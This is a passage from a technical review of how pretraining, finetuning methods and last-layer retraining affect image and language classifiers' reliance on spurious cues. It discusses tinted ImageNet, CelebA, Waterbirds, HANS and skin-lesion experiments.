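| Spurious tint | Half have their class's colour, half a random colour | All have a random colour | In-support |
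| Class frequencies | 500 classes make up 20% of the images, the other 500 make up 80% | The proportions are reversed | In-support |
| Unseen tint | No tint | All have a random colour | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

Each tinted pixel is 75% its original value and 25% the added colour, so the objects remain easy to recognise. The two tint shifts are especially easy to compare because their test images are of the same kind. For the spurious tint, the training set already contains many randomly coloured images, and the only difficulty is that colour is linked to class. The unseen tint has no such link, but its colours don't appear in training.

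The researchers applied full finetuning and LP-FT to two pretrained vision transformers of the same size, CLIP and AugReg, and also finetuned CLIP from its zero-shot head. They chose the learning rate by accuracy on images from the training source, as a developer without shifted data would have to. For comparison, they trained a transformer of the same size from scratch and measured its accuracy at different points between epochs 50 and 85. They drew a line through these measurements and used it to calculate effective robustness. Such lines are usually drawn through many different models, but the researchers say they used only one because of limited computing resources.

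The pretrained models had a lot of effective robustness on both out-of-support shifts but almost none on either in-support shift. LP-FT and the zero-shot head gave no advantage over full finetuning on the in-support shifts, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that neither strategy helps mitigate dataset biases.

Pretraining may still have helped when effective robustness is zero, because accuracy may have risen on both the original and the shifted images. Effective robustness only compares pretrained models with networks trained from scratch on the same biased images, so it does not measure how much any model used the tint.

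Varying the strength of the two biases changed little, except that the pretrained models showed some effective robustness when 90% of the training images had their class's colour. The researchers suggest that this dataset is close to an out-of-support problem because it has few randomly tinted images, and that pretraining may help a model generalise from those few. Effective robustness was slightly negative when the rarer classes made up 10% or 15% of the training data, but the line for models trained from scratch was unreliable in those cases.

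The tint result seems to conflict with the digit experiment by Trivedi and colleagues, in which LP-FT beat full finetuning by 24 points once a digit stopped matching the photograph. However, the digit matched in at least 95% of the training images, while half of the images in the main tint experiment had a random colour. The tint experiment also had a larger number of counterexamples. ImageNet has more than a million training images, so hundreds in each class had a random colour, enough for a model to learn how much to rely on colour from any starting point. LP-FT may therefore matter mainly when counterexamples are scarce, which would also fit the exception at 90%. The two experiments also differ in cue, dataset and measure, so comparing them cannot settle whether this explanation is right.

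### Dividing the natural shifts

Since natural shifts usually mix the two types, Cohen-Wang and colleagues divided the images of three ImageNet variants according to how plausibly each could have come from ImageNet. They trained a large CLIP model to tell ImageNet images from those of the variant, corrected its confidence by temperature scaling, and converted its output into a ratio of probabilities:

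p_ref(x)/p_shift(x) = [p(ref | x)/p(shift | x)] · [p(shift)/p(ref)].

Here "ref" stands for ImageNet and "shift" for the variant. The last factor corrects for the different numbers of images from the two sources. An image belongs to the out-of-support part if the ratio is below 0.2, meaning it is more than five times as likely to come from the variant as from ImageNet. Each image received its score from a classifier that had not trained on it.

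The researchers then measured the effective robustness of 55 pretrained models on each part, relative to 78 models trained from scratch.

| Variant | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Average effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | Very small on both parts |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | Small on the in-support part, much larger on the other |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | Small on the in-support part, much larger on the other |

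Out-of-support images are usually harder, so pretrained models have more room to improve on them. To check whether this explained the difference, the researchers reweighted the out-of-support images to match the difficulty of the in-support ones. They measured an image's difficulty as the share of models trained from scratch that misclassified it. On Sketch and ImageNet-R, the advantage of pretraining shrank but remained substantial.

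The in-support results for sketches come from only 162 images. A single model's accuracy on so few images has a margin of error of up to about eight points. Averaging over 55 models removes only part of this uncertainty because all of them were tested on the same images.

No pretrained model had an effective robustness above 1.80 percentage points on the full ImageNet-V2. One of the models had a billion parameters and was pretrained on data that included two billion image-caption pairs, so a lack of scale is unlikely to be the reason. But this result is weak evidence about spurious cues. Nobody has shown that accuracy falls on ImageNet-V2 because a cue stops working, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention that its images may simply be harder. The two tint shifts are much better evidence because the researchers controlled the link between colour and class.

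### Methods that pull the weights back

The theorem describes training that runs until the loss reaches its minimum. To see what happens when training stops earlier, Cohen-Wang and colleagues finetuned CLIP from its zero-shot head on the spurious tint with many settings. Low learning rates and short runs produced considerable effective robustness, even though the shift was in-support. This makes sense because the zero-shot model never saw the link between colour and class, and a model that has barely changed since then cannot have learned much of it. But these settings generally lowered accuracy on both the original and shifted images. The settings with the highest accuracy on the original images gave little effective robustness.

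Penalties and some forms of averaging also keep a model near its starting point, but the theorem does not apply to them. In the bird example, which shows the difference, the penalised version minimises the average loss over the 100 images plus (α/2)‖w − w_init‖², with α = 0.1. L2-SP uses the same form of penalty for pretrained weights.

| Method | Weight on bill | Weight on background | Score for a duck in a forest |
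|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, not finetuned | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Finetuning to the minimum | 1.39 | 2.20 | −0.81 |
| Average of several such runs | 1.39 | 2.20 | −0.81 |
| Finetuning with the penalty | 1.53 | 1.09 | 0.44 |
| Average of pretrained and finetuned weights | 1.69 | 1.10 | 0.59 |

Averaging several finetuned models does not help here, because every run reaches the same weights on bill and background. In Ramé and colleagues' terms, the error is entirely bias.

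The penalty and the average with the pretrained model correct the mistake because both bring back weights from before the model saw the biased data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make the same argument for averaging the weights or outputs of a zero-shot model and a finetuned one. They expect this to help even when dataset bias is the main problem, because the zero-shot model is independent of the biased dataset. Their tint experiments included neither such averaging nor a penalty towards the pretrained weights, so they are no evidence against either method.

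As in the one-weight illustration, the correction works only if the pretrained model favoured the core feature. It also lowers training accuracy, here from 90% to 80%, because the penalised model follows the bill when bill and background disagree, while the unpenalised model follows the background. If the background later matched the label only half the time, the penalised model would still be right on 80% of images, but the unpenalised model's accuracy would fall to 50%.

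The theorem also assumes that the loss has a minimum. If some set of weights classifies every training image correctly, scaling those weights up always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without end. Large networks can often fit all their training images, particularly in small datasets, so the theorem only suggests what may happen in them. The tint experiments support the rule of thumb better than the proof does.

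### Sixty-four portraits

If the training data determine how much a model relies on a cue, changing the data should work better than changing the starting point. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA's hair-colour task. They finetuned a CLIP model on the full dataset, starting from a zero-shot head for "blond" and "non-blond". Its worst-group accuracy was barely higher than expected from models trained from scratch with the same average accuracy.

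They then made a much smaller dataset of 64 images. Half were original portraits, and the other half were copies in which an image-editing model, InstructPix2Pix, had changed blond hair to brown or black, or dark hair to blond. The model sometimes altered skin tone and eye colour too, so the researchers kept only the changes inside the region marked as hair and blurred the edges of that region. The images in each pair were otherwise the same, so age, hairstyle and other attributes were useless for predicting hair colour. All the people in the dataset were women.

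After finetuning on these 64 images, the CLIP model had high average accuracy and was considerably more robust than after finetuning on all of CelebA. The researchers averaged the results over 64 random selections of portraits, so the outcome does not depend on one lucky selection. Models trained from scratch on edited portraits were also robust, but they needed many more images to reach a similar average accuracy.

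The theorem suggests why a dataset without men would help a model classify blond men. Gender does not vary in a dataset of women, so training does not push the model to change how it uses gender, and how it treats men depends on the starting weights. The pretrained model did carry over what it had learned from women to men better than models trained from scratch did. Removing men from the data turned an in-support problem, in which pretraining does little, into an out-of-support one, in which it helps.

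The comparison changes the size of the dataset as well as its bias. Sixty-four images span at most 64 directions, while CLIP's image features have hundreds of dimensions, so finetuning may leave much of the zero-shot model intact whether or not the images are biased. Finetuning on 64 ordinary CelebA portraits would separate the two effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler dataset of unedited portraits of women, half of them blond. This too produced an accurate and robust model, although they found editing more effective.

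The method also requires the developer to know the cue, or at least which property should determine the label and how to change only that property. This is feasible for hair colour but would be much harder for a chest X-ray, where changing only the signs of pneumonia requires medical judgement.

### Pretraining with a debiased head

A developer who cannot build a new dataset can also finetune on the biased one and correct the head afterwards. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on FMoW, a satellite image dataset, training on images from 2002 to 2012 and testing on images from 2016 and 2017. They measured accuracy in the region where the model did worst, so a model had to handle both newer images and regions that were rare in training. They used a CLIP network with LP-FT to handle the newer images. For the rare regions, they used Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer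 on data that gives every group equal weight.

Pretraining and reweighting each produced some effective robustness, and combining them produced the most. The researchers also compared which test images each method corrected. An image counted as corrected if a model trained from scratch often got it wrong and the improved model usually got it right. The two methods corrected mostly different images, and the combination corrected most of both sets, which supports the view that they address different failures. However, the researchers retrained the last layer on validation images from outside the training distribution, so some of the gain from reweighting may come from training on different images rather than from the balance between regions.

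The researchers repeated the experiment with a cue they controlled. In the CIFAR-10 training images, 80% had a tint specific to their class and 20% had a random tint. The test images all had random tints and a black border absent from training. Instead of reweighting, the researchers trained on randomly tinted images, which removes the cue. Combining this with pretraining gave the highest accuracy on the shifted images, though not the highest effective robustness. The two remedies corrected more of the same images than they had on FMoW, which is unsurprising because every test image had both a border and an uninformative tint.

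Such mixtures of shifts are probably common in practice. *An Analysis of Model Robustness* (2025) proposes a systematic way to build them from a single attribute, such as the background colour behind a simple drawn shape. In the training images, the colour can be correlated with the shape, or some colours can be rare or missing, while in the test images every colour is equally likely. Tests built this way can measure each kind of shift separately.

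### Rare counterexamples in text

The main evidence that pretraining can help against a known cue comes from language models. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) tests them on two tasks. The first is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, a training set of 393,000 sentence pairs, the second sentence usually follows if all its words also occur in the first. HANS, a test set built to expose this cue, contains pairs for which the rule fails. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply that the manager saw the tourists. The second task is to recognise paraphrases. Models trained on QQP, a collection of question pairs, tend to label two questions with the same words as paraphrases, and the PAWS test set contains pairs that share the same words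 but differ in meaning.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base architecture, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much text. On HANS, pretraining raised accuracy from chance to as much as 77%, and both larger models and more pretraining text helped. The gain does not seem to come from higher accuracy on MNLI. Another network without pretraining scored 78.1% on MNLI, ten points more than BERT without pretraining, but only 49.1% on HANS. On PAWS, pretraining made little difference.

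Tu and colleagues traced the gains on HANS to a small number of training examples. MNLI contains 727 pairs, about one in 540, in which every word of the second sentence occurs in the first but the second does not follow from it. To test whether such examples mattered, the researchers removed pairs whose second sentence does not follow from the first, starting with those that shared the most words. When the removals reached 6.4%, most pretrained models were no better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did no harm.

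The models therefore needed counterexamples, but pretraining let them learn from far fewer. The number they needed depended on the pattern. When the researchers trained directly on examples like those in the test sets, all the models soon reached 100% on HANS but only about 90% on PAWS, even with almost 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex, and QQP contains only 247 comparable counterexamples.

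Training BERT-base on related datasets at the same time raised its accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS and from 62.5% to 68.2% on HANS. This improvement also depended on counterexamples in the main training set. Removing 228 counterexamples from QQP lowered accuracy on PAWS to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%.

Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining does not let models extrapolate to patterns absent from the finetuning data, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that it helps specifically with extrapolation. They disagree partly about what counts as extrapolation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider learning a rule from a handful of counterexamples a limited kind of extrapolation, and compare it with their own exception, in which 90% of the images had their class's tint. They expect pretraining to help a little in such cases without removing the underlying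 bias.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Blond men make up only 1% of CelebA, yet pretraining gave hardly any effective robustness there. It raised accuracy on HANS by up to 27 points, with even rarer counterexamples. Rarity alone therefore cannot predict when pretraining will help. The pretrained model must also be able to learn the pattern in the counterexamples quickly. Pretraining on text may teach a model enough grammar to determine that the manager did not see the tourists, and a few hundred examples may then be enough for it to use that knowledge.

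The two studies also differ on how long to finetune. BERT-base stopped improving on MNLI after about three epochs but continued to improve on HANS until about the tenth, because it took longer to fit the rare counterexamples. For CLIP on tinted images, shorter finetuning gave higher effective robustness. The difference is probably due to the models' starting points. Zero-shot CLIP can already classify the images without using the tint, so finetuning mostly risks weakening that ability. BERT starts with a random head and cannot do the task, and it can learn not to rely on the cue only from the counterexamples. A strong penalty on movement from the pretrained weights might keep CLIP from relying on the tint but prevent BERT from learning those examples.

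## Waterbirds and the retraining of the last layer

The spurious cue in Waterbirds is scenery, which pretrained features capture well. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) found that CLIP recognises 81% of ocean pictures without finetuning.

Their preprint compares several ways of using CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer image-text model from Google, on two versions of the Waterbirds training set. In the standard version, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. In the other, all of them do, so the training images contain no counterexamples. Both versions use the same test images. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the LP-FT model with those of the zero-shot model.

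| Worst-group accuracy | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.3% | 51.3% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| Linear probing | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| LP-FT | 72.6% | 23.8% | 70.3% | 19.4% |
| WiSE-FT | 67.0% | 22.0% | 67.3% | 21.7% |

When the training set contained counterexamples, all three trained methods beat the zero-shot model, and LP-FT did best. Without counterexamples, all three scored less than half as high as the zero-shot model. This is worse than guessing, which would be right about half the time, so these models must be following the background on most images in their worst group.

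For linear probing, the fall from 51.3% to 24.5% comes entirely from the new head. This agrees with the earlier two-feature example, in which pretraining protected a model against a perfect cue only if the head was also pretrained. As in Trivedi and colleagues' digit test, the finetuning stage of LP-FT improved on the probe at 95% but not at 100%.

Averaging with the zero-shot weights did not help on Waterbirds. In the worked example with the bill and the background, averaging corrected the mistake because the pretrained model put no weight on the background. Zero-shot CLIP is a much worse model to average with, since it misclassifies almost half of the images in its own worst group.

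In a second test, Zaazou and Thomas pasted pictures of men and women onto construction sites and kitchens, and averaging helped considerably. When gender and setting were perfectly correlated, worst-group accuracy rose from 4.9% with LP-FT to 32.7% with WiSE-FT for CLIP, and from 6.2% to 36.1% for SigLIP 2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had predicted that averaging with a zero-shot model could reduce a dataset's bias. But with a perfect correlation, the models did better still without any finetuning, with CLIP scoring 48.3% and SigLIP 2 scoring 64.2%.

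### How reliable the comparison is

The comparison leaves out ordinary full finetuning, so it cannot show whether probing first made finetuning safer. LP-FT also did not start from the probe in the table. Zaazou and Thomas trained that probe for 30 epochs but the LP-FT head for only five, and Ren and colleagues showed that the length of probing can change the result a lot. For WiSE-FT, Zaazou and Thomas mixed the two models equally in every experiment instead of tuning the proportion, and they do not specify how they combined the two heads.

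Some of the figures are inconsistent. In a separate comparison of pretrained checkpoints, linear probing with the same CLIP weights and a perfect cue scored 19.6% instead of 24.5%. In the gender test, one method has an average accuracy of 56.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 68.6%, which is impossible because the average cannot be lower than the accuracy of the worst group.

Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little, but removing the counterexamples lowered each trained method's score by between 37 and 51 points. Kirichenko and colleagues had already found a similar drop with a different network. They finetuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and its worst-group accuracy was 74.9% with the usual training set and 31.9% without the counterexamples.

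The drop also occurs with unedited photographs, not only with pasted images. Zaazou and Thomas used photographs of two pairs of similar bird species, and each species always appeared in its own setting during training. With CLIP, LP-FT reached a worst-group accuracy of 23.2% on one pair and 19.2% on the other.

### Removing the background from the features

If the head uses the background because the features encode it, one remedy is to remove that information from the features before training the head. Zaazou and Thomas do this with a two-phase method called background-invariant anchor pretraining (BAP).

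In the first phase, they cut a bird out of its photograph and paste it onto K random scenes. A frozen copy f* of the image encoder computes the features of each picture. Their average, rescaled to length 1, becomes the bird's anchor:

a = z̄/‖z̄‖, with z̄ = (1/K) Σₖ f*(bird on scene k).

In the second phase, they train the encoder f to give the same bird the same features on any new scene, by minimising

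1 − cos( f(bird on a new scene), a ).

They then freeze the encoder and train an ordinary linear probe on Waterbirds.

The anchor is useful if the features of a picture are roughly the sum of a part for the bird and a part for the scene. In that case, averaging over many scenes keeps the bird's part and replaces the scene's part with a mean that is the same for every bird. To test this, Zaazou and Thomas took 300,000 pictures of objects pasted onto scenes and compared the features of each picture with the sum of the features of the object alone and the scene alone. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.66 for DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions.

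These scores probably overstate how additive the features are, because the features of natural images all point in roughly similar directions. Three vectors with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.7 would score 0.76 on this test even without any additive structure.

A data-matched control tested whether the gain came from the method or simply from seeing birds on random scenes. The control model was trained on the same pasted pictures with the same amount of computation, but it learned to classify the birds by their true labels in the ordinary way. It also finished with a linear probe on Waterbirds.

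The next table shows results with the perfect cue. Background sensitivity is the distance between the average features of the same birds on land and on water, divided by the spread of the features within those two sets.

| Model | CLIP: worst-group accuracy | CLIP: background sensitivity | SigLIP 2: worst-group accuracy | SigLIP 2: background sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 24.5% | 30.4 | 21.9% | 36.8 |
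| LP-FT | 23.8% | 38.5 | 19.4% | 45.1 |
| Data-matched control | 71.4% | 9.8 | 76.8% | 12.3 |
| BAP and linear probing | 91.8% | 2.2 | 92.7% | 2.5 |

LP-FT made the features more sensitive to the background than they were before finetuning. This hardly changed the accuracy, because the untouched features already contained enough background information for the head to use. After BAP, a head trained on the same biased images had little background information left to use. BAP was almost as accurate when the background matched the label in every training image as when it matched in the usual 95%, where BAP reached 92.1% with CLIP.

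BAP's lead over the control depends on the pretrained model. With OpenAI's CLIP weights instead of the LAION weights used for the table, BAP reached 91.1%, with a standard deviation of almost five points, and the control reached 87.4%. Most of the protection in that case came from the pasted pictures rather than the method of training on them.

Those pictures also qualify the claim that BAP works without counterexamples. Waterbirds takes its birds from the same photo collection as BAP, and Zaazou and Thomas excluded every bird in the Waterbirds validation and test sets. The roughly 5,000 birds they used must therefore be mostly those in the Waterbirds training set, shown on random scenes. Although the probe is trained without ducks in forests, the encoder has been trained on ducks in many settings. BAP is thus closer to Cohen-Wang and colleagues' use of edited portraits, which changed the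 data, than to a method that preserves features.

It preserves the features of the birds well, though, and this matters for telling similar species apart. When two random directions replaced the anchors, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%, but accuracy on the unedited photographs of similar species fell to 11.7% and 7.1%. Mapping many scenes to one point is enough to suppress the background, but without the anchors the encoder loses the features that distinguish species.

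BAP removes the features CLIP uses to recognise scenery. The share of ocean pictures that CLIP recognised fell from 81% to 1%, and the share of rainforest pictures fell from 79% to 5%. The encoder must also stay frozen after BAP, because finetuning it on the biased images quickly lowered worst-group accuracy again.

The method requires a cue that can be cut away from the object, so it would not work for gender in CelebA. Otherwise, it needs neither many cut-outs nor precise ones. Fifty cut-out birds gave results within three points of those from the full set if each bird appeared on enough scenes, and rough rectangular cut-outs still gave 82.5%.

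### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues instead left the background information in the features. They first asked whether a network that misclassifies ducks in forests has failed to learn what ducks look like. They finetuned a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird type and background, then tested it on the original images and on the same birds against plain grey.

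| Birds on the matching background in training | Worst-group accuracy, original test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without counterexamples recognised the birds almost perfectly when no misleading background was present. The class scores for an image were also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network therefore has information about both, and it fails when a misleading background contributes more to the sum than the bird does. Retraining the last layer could change those contributions without changing the features.

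Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), works as follows:

1. Finetune the pretrained network on the whole training set in the ordinary way, without using group labels.
2. Discard the head and compute the features of held-out images whose groups are known.
3. Keep all the images of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from every other group.
4. Train a new linear head on this balanced set, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to zero.
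5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the ten heads.

Because the features are fixed, averaging the heads gives exactly the same class scores as an ensemble would and avoids the problems of averaging whole networks. The penalty in step 4 is important because the balanced set for Waterbirds has only about 500 images, each with 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.

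The researchers compared DFR with Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method, which gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss. Group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set. The text datasets are MultiNLI, where negation words are the cue for a contradiction, and CivilComments, where mention of a group such as women or Muslims is a cue for whether a comment is toxic.

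| Dataset | Ordinary finetuning: worst group / average | DFR: worst group / average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 92.9% / 94.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% | 69.9% |

DFR roughly matched Group DRO on three of the four datasets, and it required fitting only a logistic regression. It lowered the average accuracy, which is weighted towards the groups where the cue is right. So on these datasets, much of the reliance on the cue came from the head. The results of Zaazou and Thomas support this. At 95% correlation, DFR reached 91.3% with CLIP and 92.2% with SigLIP 2, about 20 points more than LP-FT.

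### The need for balanced groups

DFR needs held-out images in which the cue often points to the wrong class, and someone must label the cue in them. Balancing the classes alone is not enough, because a set with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds can still have nearly all of them on the matching background. Zaazou and Thomas weighted the classes equally when training their linear probe, and its worst-group accuracy was still only 61.6%.

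The method of balancing the groups also matters. Kirichenko and colleagues discard images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. They cite earlier work in which keeping all the images and sampling the smaller groups more often did not produce a robust classifier.

A later method, automatic feature reweighting, reduces the need for labels. It finetunes on 80% of the training data, then retrains the head on the other 20%, giving more weight to images on which the network did badly, which are often the counterexamples. In Zaazou and Thomas's comparison, it reached 89.1% with CLIP and 91.3% with SigLIP 2, although they chose its main setting by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images. They left both reweighting methods out of their tests at 100% because there are no counterexamples to give more weight to when the cue is perfect.

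DFR can work even when a cue perfectly predicts the label in the finetuning data, as long as the data used to retrain the head includes counterexamples. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the two small groups before finetuning on Waterbirds and used them only to retrain the head. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%, with at most 56 images per group in each balanced set. The network had thus learned useful features of birds without counterexamples.

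### What finetuning does to the features

Retraining the head on balanced data also lets us judge the features separately from the head. The worst-group accuracies below are all from Kirichenko and colleagues. In the last row, the balanced images came from the training set instead of the validation set.

| How the network got its features | Waterbirds: own head / retrained head | CelebA: own head / retrained head |
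|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet and finetuned | 74.9% / 92.9% | 46.9% / 88.3% |
| Pretrained only | – / 88.7% | – / 73.1% |
| Trained from scratch on the biased data | 6.9% / 53.9% | 39.8% / 85.0% |
| Pretrained, then finetuned without the smallest groups | 31.9% / 89.9% | 21.7% / 89.0% |

With a retrained last layer, untouched ImageNet features reached 88.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 74.9% for the finetuned network with its original last layer. But finetuning on the biased images also improved the features, which reached 92.9% with a retrained last layer. On CelebA, finetuning improved the features by 15 points. Finetuning did not damage the features in either case, so preserving the pretrained features exactly would have lowered accuracy.

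Pretraining matters more for Waterbirds than for CelebA. Waterbirds has too few training images for a network to learn good features of birds from scratch. CelebA has more than 30 times as many, and a network trained on it from scratch did nearly as well after last-layer retraining as a pretrained one.

A network's worst-group accuracy before retraining is a poor measure of the quality of its features. On Waterbirds, raising the weight decay tenfold lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 24.1%, but retraining the last layer raised it to 88.0%. Most of the experiments described so far compare finetuning methods only by the accuracy of each network with its original last layer, which can make the features look much worse than they are.

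Kirichenko and colleagues summarise a follow-up study, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov and colleagues, 2022), that used DFR to systematically compare the features learned by different training methods. It found that features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from specialised methods such as Group DRO. If so, much of the benefit of the specialised methods comes from a better last layer.

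The new head should be fitted to images the network has not trained on. On CelebA, a head retrained on a balanced part of the training set reached 80.7%, compared with 88.3% for one retrained on held-out images. Leaving blond men out of finetuning and using them only for the head raised the result to 89.0%. A likely reason is that the network had memorised the few blond men it trained on, so their features no longer resembled those of new blond men.

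Retraining more than the last layer did not improve accuracy on Waterbirds. Retraining the last two layers gave the same accuracy as retraining only the last, and retraining the last block of layers gave 90.7%. Finetuning the whole pretrained network on only the balanced images gave 89.3%.

Retraining the last layer cannot recover a core feature that the network never learned. The researchers tested this on networks without pretraining, using Dominoes, a dataset of images with a simple picture in the top half as the cue and a harder one below that determines the label. When the cue matched the label in every training image, a retrained last layer could still recover the core feature if the lower picture was a digit or a piece of clothing. It did less well if the lower picture was a photograph of a car or truck and the cue was an easy digit. When the cue did not match the label in at least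 1% of training images, the core feature was recoverable in every version of the dataset.

### When the core feature is noisier than the cue

In Waterbirds, the bird always determines the label, while the background indicates the wrong label 5% of the time. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) argues that this is why DFR works there, and that DFR can fail when the core feature is less reliable than the spurious one.

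In their model, the label is a core signal plus noise, y = u + ε_core, and the cue is the label plus other noise, y + ε_cue. In the new setting, the cue no longer contains any information about the label. Let η²_core and η²_cue be the variances of the two kinds of noise. The training loss is lowest when the core feature has the share

α = η²_cue / (η²_core + η²_cue)

of the weight and the cue has the rest. The network thus uses both, and relies more on whichever has less noise.

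If the network has room for only a few features, it may learn a mixture of the two that no head can separate. Suppose that it has one feature, that this feature mixes core signal and cue in the proportions above, and that the core signal has a variance of 1. Retraining the head can then only rescale the mixture. Working out the mean squared error in the new setting gives the following values:

| Core noise | Cue noise | Share of the core feature | Error before retraining | Error after retraining | Lowest possible error |
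|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.686 | 0.178 | 0.04 |

Retraining brings the error within 25% of the minimum when there is little core noise, but leaves it more than four times the minimum when the noise levels are swapped. To recover the core signal, the head has to scale up the whole mixture, including the cue, which is now just noise.

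Ye and colleagues prove similar results for two-layer linear networks. When the core feature has less noise than the cue, the error after long training and retraining of the head is at most (1 + η²_core/η²_cue) times the minimum. When the core feature has more noise, they prove a lower bound on the error, which can be far above the minimum if the cue has very little noise. The proofs assume unlimited data and random starting weights, so they do not directly describe a pretrained network.

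The researchers' experiment with Dominoes used a network pretrained on ImageNet. They varied the noise in the core feature and the cue, and compared heads retrained on the network's features from before and after finetuning. Finetuning improved the features when the core feature was less noisy than the cue, but made them worse when it was noisier. When the core feature is noisier, preserving pretrained features helps against a spurious cue, provided that the head later learns from data without the cue.

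Their method, freeze-then-train, is designed for this case. It finds the most prominent features of the new dataset without using the labels, for example by principal component analysis, which picks the directions in which the data vary most. It then freezes these features and trains the rest as usual. Training therefore cannot discard a frozen core feature just because the spurious cue predicts the labels better.

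Ye and colleagues report average gains over other methods of 1.4, 0.3 and 4.1 percentage points on three datasets with spurious cues, and gains of up to 9 points. The benefit was largest where the noise was large. Medical data may be noisy in this way, because experts sometimes assign the wrong diagnosis, so the signs of a disease predict the recorded label imperfectly.

### What a retrained head still uses

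High worst-group accuracy does not prove that a head ignores the cue. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated DFR on Waterbirds and got nearly the same result as the original. They then applied it to photographs of skin lesions, in which almost half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, while no malignant one does. To create the missing group of malignant lesions with patches, they pasted patches into some of the malignant images in the validation and test sets.

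| Group | Ordinary finetuning | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that the worst group improved from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they define the worst group as the one that was lowest before retraining. After retraining, the lowest group is benign lesions without a patch, so by the usual definition the improvement is from 64.4% to 77.7%. The new head detected more cancers but also produced more false positives.

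To see what the head relied on, the researchers mapped the image regions that activated individual features. Some features responded only to the patch, and DFR gave these a weight of zero. Others responded only to the lesion. A third group responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images that had one, and DFR kept some of these. A linear head gives each feature a single weight, so it cannot keep a feature's response to the lesion while removing its response to the patch. Le and colleagues caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

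After retraining, the model was more accurate on images with a patch than on those without one, for both benign and malignant lesions, which also suggests that the head still uses patches. All the patches on benign lesions are real and all those on malignant lesions are pasted in, so the head may have learned to tell the two kinds apart. That would be a new spurious cue, introduced by the images meant to remove the old one. The balanced set contained at most 60 images per group, which makes it easier for the head to learn such a cue.

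### Whitening the features before probing

Most developers have no images with labelled cues. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) proposes a change to linear probing that doesn't require such images. The change addresses a bias in how linear heads learn.

Training usually favours small weights, either through an explicit penalty or because gradient descent tends towards such solutions when it can separate the classes. A feature that varies a lot needs only a small weight to have a large effect on the score, so the head prefers it to an equally predictive feature that varies less. If vₖ is the effect of a one-standard-deviation change along the k-th principal direction of the features, and λₖ is the variance in that direction, the usual penalty on the squared weights equals

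Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ.

A linear probe needs only small weights to use directions with a large variance. This may contribute to its weak results on Waterbirds. In Zaazou and Thomas's plots of CLIP features, the images group first by background and then by type of bird, which suggests that the background accounts for more of the variation.

Whitening removes the difference by rotating the features so that they are uncorrelated and dividing each by its standard deviation. The penalty is then Σₖ vₖ². When there are few images relative to the number of features, some estimated variances are close to zero, and dividing by their square roots would amplify noise. Holstege and colleagues therefore adjust the variance estimates.

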